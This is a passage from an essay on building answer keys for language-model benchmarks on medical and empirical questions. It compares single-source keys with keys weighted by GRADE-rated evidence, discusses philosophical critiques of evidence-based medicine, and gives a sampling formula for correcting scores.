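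A test doesn't need to cover a whole subject, but questions with reviews may be easier than the rest. Models do better on frequently cited reviews, so a test limited to reviewed topics could overstate their reliability on obscure ones.

The builder can measure how serious this is by writing the questions before looking for reviews, ideally using questions people have really asked, and then publishing the share that had no review. Commissioning new syntheses for a random sample of the questions without reviews would show whether models do worse on them.

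### Many verdicts would be uncertain

High-certainty evidence is uncommon. In *High quality of the evidence for medical and other health-related interventions was uncommon in Cochrane systematic reviews* (2016), Fleming and colleagues looked at the first-listed main outcome in 608 reviews that used GRADE. The evidence for that outcome was high-certainty in 13.5% of the reviews, moderate in 30.8%, low in 31.7% and very low in 24.0%.

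Howick and colleagues set a stricter standard in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective according to high quality evidence* (2022). They counted treatments with a statistically significant benefit, high-certainty evidence and a favorable interpretation by the reviewers. Of 1,567 treatments, 87 (5.6%) met all three. This doesn't mean that most treatments fail, because the other 94.4% include many whose effects nobody has established, along with treatments that proved useless in good trials.

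If a builder chose outcomes in the proportions that Fleming and colleagues found, a model that always expressed low certainty would average 0.73 under the illustrative scoring scheme, provided it got every direction right. It could get some wrong, because only the very low ratings, about a quarter of the total, leave the direction open.

The builder can also choose a different mix of certainty levels from the natural one. Getting 125 questions at each of the four levels would require looking through about 930 outcomes, since high ratings are the scarcest. That is manageable because most of the work is reading ratings reviewers have already published. The high-certainty group should include treatments with little or no effect, such as omega-3 for preventing deaths, so that a model can't score well by predicting a benefit whenever the evidence is strong.

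### Reviews fall behind, and models may notice

A review can be out of date by the time it is published. The median time from literature search to publication was eight months in 2013, down from 14 months in 2008. Cochrane once aimed to update its reviews every two years, but it now prioritizes the most clinically important ones.

In its update of the 12 Cochrane reviews, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies where the original reviews had 64. After people checked the results, two reviews gained a statistically significant effect and one lost it. Twelve reviews are too few to estimate how common such changes are, and an effect may gain or lose significance without changing direction. Still, a model that reported the newer result in those three cases could lose marks for a correct answer if it were graded against the original review.

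Single-source keys have this problem too, usually without a search date to show how current they are. With a weighed key, the judge can at least identify the answers most likely to be affected. If a reply cites a study published after the search date, the judge can set the reply aside until someone has read the study. The builder can also use AI screening to look for new trials every few months. AI screening is imperfect but suits this task, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check, and a trial it misses would probably have gone unnoticed anyway.

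It is harder to grade an answer fairly when it draws on the same trials the reviewers used but reaches a different conclusion. Hemilä and Chalker disagree with Cochrane about zinc lozenges, and a model might follow their arguments and answer that lozenges "probably" shorten colds. The scheme would give that answer 0.67, because it is one level away from the stored rating. Right-or-wrong marking could give it zero. Partial credit therefore reduces the penalty for reasonable dissent, and audits like those Huang and colleagues ran for DeepFact provide a way to appeal.

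Such a key still gives official reviewers more weight than anyone else, which seems reasonable as a starting point because they have published their method and reasons. But the builder should describe the score as agreement with an assessment of the evidence made on a stated date, not as agreement with the truth.

### What philosophers object to

Philosophers were criticizing evidence-based medicine well before anyone applied it to language models. Some of their arguments apply only to fixed rankings of study designs, but others also apply to GRADE.

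John Worrall, in *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?* (2002), questions the special status of randomized trials. The common claim that randomization balances all the other causes of an outcome between the groups is true, he argues, only on average over endless repetitions. In any single trial, chance can leave one group older or sicker, and with enough possible causes, some will almost certainly be unbalanced. He thinks the clearest benefit of randomization is that it stops doctors from choosing who gets the treatment, and other methods can sometimes do that too.

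He uses ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, to illustrate the harm of insisting on trials. Early reports suggested that with ECMO, survival among newborns with severe breathing failure had risen from about one in five to four in five. Doctors ran randomized trials anyway. In a large British trial, 54 of the 92 babies who received ordinary care died, compared with 30 of the 93 assigned to ECMO.

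The statistician Stephen Senn gives the main defense of randomization in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials* (2013). The individual causes don't all have to balance, because only their combined effect on the outcome matters. That effect shows up as variation between patients within each group, and the confidence interval already allows for it. Bias from doctors' choices doesn't show up this way, so an observational study can have a narrow interval around the wrong answer.

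Worrall's argument is strong against a hierarchy that ranks every randomized trial above every observational study. It is weaker against GRADE, which can lower the rating of a poor trial and raise that of a good observational study. GRADE could have raised the early ECMO results from low to moderate certainty, because the risk of death had fallen by more than half. But the starting level still depends on randomization, and careful observational studies of a modest effect may never be rated above "low".

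Nancy Cartwright argues in *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?* (2007) that a trial can show that something worked for the people in it, but whether it will work elsewhere depends on conditions the trial may not have measured. She and Jeremy Hardie later discussed a nutrition program that seemed to work in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu but did little in Bangladesh. The program taught mothers how to feed their children, but in many of the Bangladeshi households, men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what.

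A hierarchy of study designs doesn't address whether a result will hold in a new setting. GRADE treats this as indirectness, but raters normally lower the certainty only when they have a reason to expect a different effect. Cartwright would want positive evidence that the necessary conditions are present. Defenders of GRADE can answer that drugs seldom work very differently in different groups of people, so it is sensible in medicine to assume a similar effect. That assumption is much less safe for teaching methods or social programs. For those questions, the answer key should name the setting, and whoever builds the key should lower the certainty when nobody has checked whether local conditions match.

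In *Down with the Hierarchies* (2014), Jacob Stegenga objects that ranking studies by their design ignores most of what makes a study good or bad, such as its size and how many participants dropped out. GRADE largely answers this objection by taking such details into account. Stegenga also objects that methods for weighing evidence leave so much room for judgment that different people can reach different conclusions from the same studies.

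The choice of quality scale can decide the conclusion drawn from a set of studies. In 1999, Jüni and colleagues used 25 quality scales to sort the same 17 trials, which compared two forms of a blood-thinning drug, into better and worse ones. With six of the scales, only the worse trials showed an advantage for the newer form, while with seven others, only the better trials did.

GRADE avoids adding up points in this way, and raters have to give a reason for each deduction. They still need judgment to decide how serious a flaw is, so Stegenga's complaint still applies. The best defense is that trained people agree with each other much more when they use GRADE than when they rely on first impressions, and that building a single-source key also takes judgment, usually with no record of why one paper was chosen over another.

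In *Medical Nihilism* (2018), Stegenga goes further and argues that we should have little confidence in medical treatments generally, because bias enters research easily and many apparent successes have failed. If he is right, even GRADE's "high" rating is sometimes too high, and a weighed key would be too lenient toward confident answers. Few doctors would go that far, but Gartlehner and colleagues found that high-certainty findings were less stable than users of reviews had expected, which gives his argument some support.

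### Cheaper partial fixes

A builder who doesn't have the resources to build a full weighed key can still remove some of the errors. The easiest step is to have the judge separate claims the reference doesn't mention from claims it contradicts. This helped most of the judges that Valjakka and colleagues tested.

Another option is to find two or more sources for each answer. This works well for slips and misprints if one source didn't copy from the other, but it is less reliable when research conflicts. Suppose five trials of a treatment found a benefit and five didn't, as in Seppa's count for zinc. Two trials picked at random would agree 44% of the time, so the builder would often miss the conflict. Three would all agree 17% of the time. Even several sources may agree only because the builder searched for firm results.

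Dropping disputed items also takes little work, but in medicine it removes the questions where a careful model would be most useful. A builder who drops items should publish how many and why, so that nobody takes a high score as evidence that a model handles unsettled questions well.

The most useful compromise is probably to weigh only a random sample and use it to correct the overall score:

corrected score = score on the full test + (sample score with the weighed key − sample score with the single-source key)

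For example, suppose a model scores 70% on 1,000 questions with a single-source key. On a random 100 of them, it scores 72% with that key and 61% with a key based on weighed evidence. The corrected score for the full set is 70 + (61 − 72) = 59%. If 15 of the 100 answers changed from right to wrong and 4 changed from wrong to right, the margin of error is about eight points either way. This estimate is precise enough to show that the original score was too high, but not to rank models with similar scores.

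The formula needs both answer keys to use the same scale, so partial credit for certainty would have to be reported separately. The sample must also include questions without reviews, or the correction won't apply to them. If reviews exist for all 100 questions, the work takes about 33 hours.

A small error rate in a sample can hide a serious problem. Zabaleta and Lin checked 500 of the 36,816 records that their models had excluded and found only two that belonged in the review. At that 0.4% rate, they would have missed about 147 relevant records, though the true number could plausibly be from about 20 to 530. Since they had found 1,819 relevant records, they could have missed as little as 1% or as much as 23% of the total. A builder should decide in advance how large an error would matter, then choose a sample big enough to detect it.

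### Which method to use

The right method depends on the question, what would happen if someone trusted a wrong score, and whether a good review exists. Trusting a wrong score on a question about zinc for colds would usually do little harm, but on a question about whether to stop taking a heart medicine it could do serious harm, especially if a hospital will use the test to choose a model.

| Type of question | Stakes | Available reviews | What to use |
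|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fact, such as a date or a boiling point | Any | Not needed | A single citation |
| What a particular document or guideline says | Any | Not needed | That document, with its date or version |
| Settled empirical question, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer | Any | Several that agree | A single citation, after a quick look at a second source |
| Disputed empirical question | Low | Recent and relevant | The review's verdict and certainty level |
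| Disputed empirical question | Low | None | Several sources, leaving the question out if they conflict |
| Disputed empirical question | High | Recent and relevant | The review's verdict, with two people checking that the rating fits the question |
| Disputed empirical question | High | None, or out of date | A new synthesis, with AI doing the screening and people checking the data and rating the certainty |
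| Large existing test with single-source answers | Mixed | Some | A weighed random sample to correct the scores |
| Question about values | Any | Useful only for the factual parts | No stored verdict |

If a new synthesis of the evidence for a high-stakes question is too expensive, the builder should leave the question out and list it as a gap. If the builder grades answers against a single citation instead, users might take the score as evidence that a model is safe to rely on.
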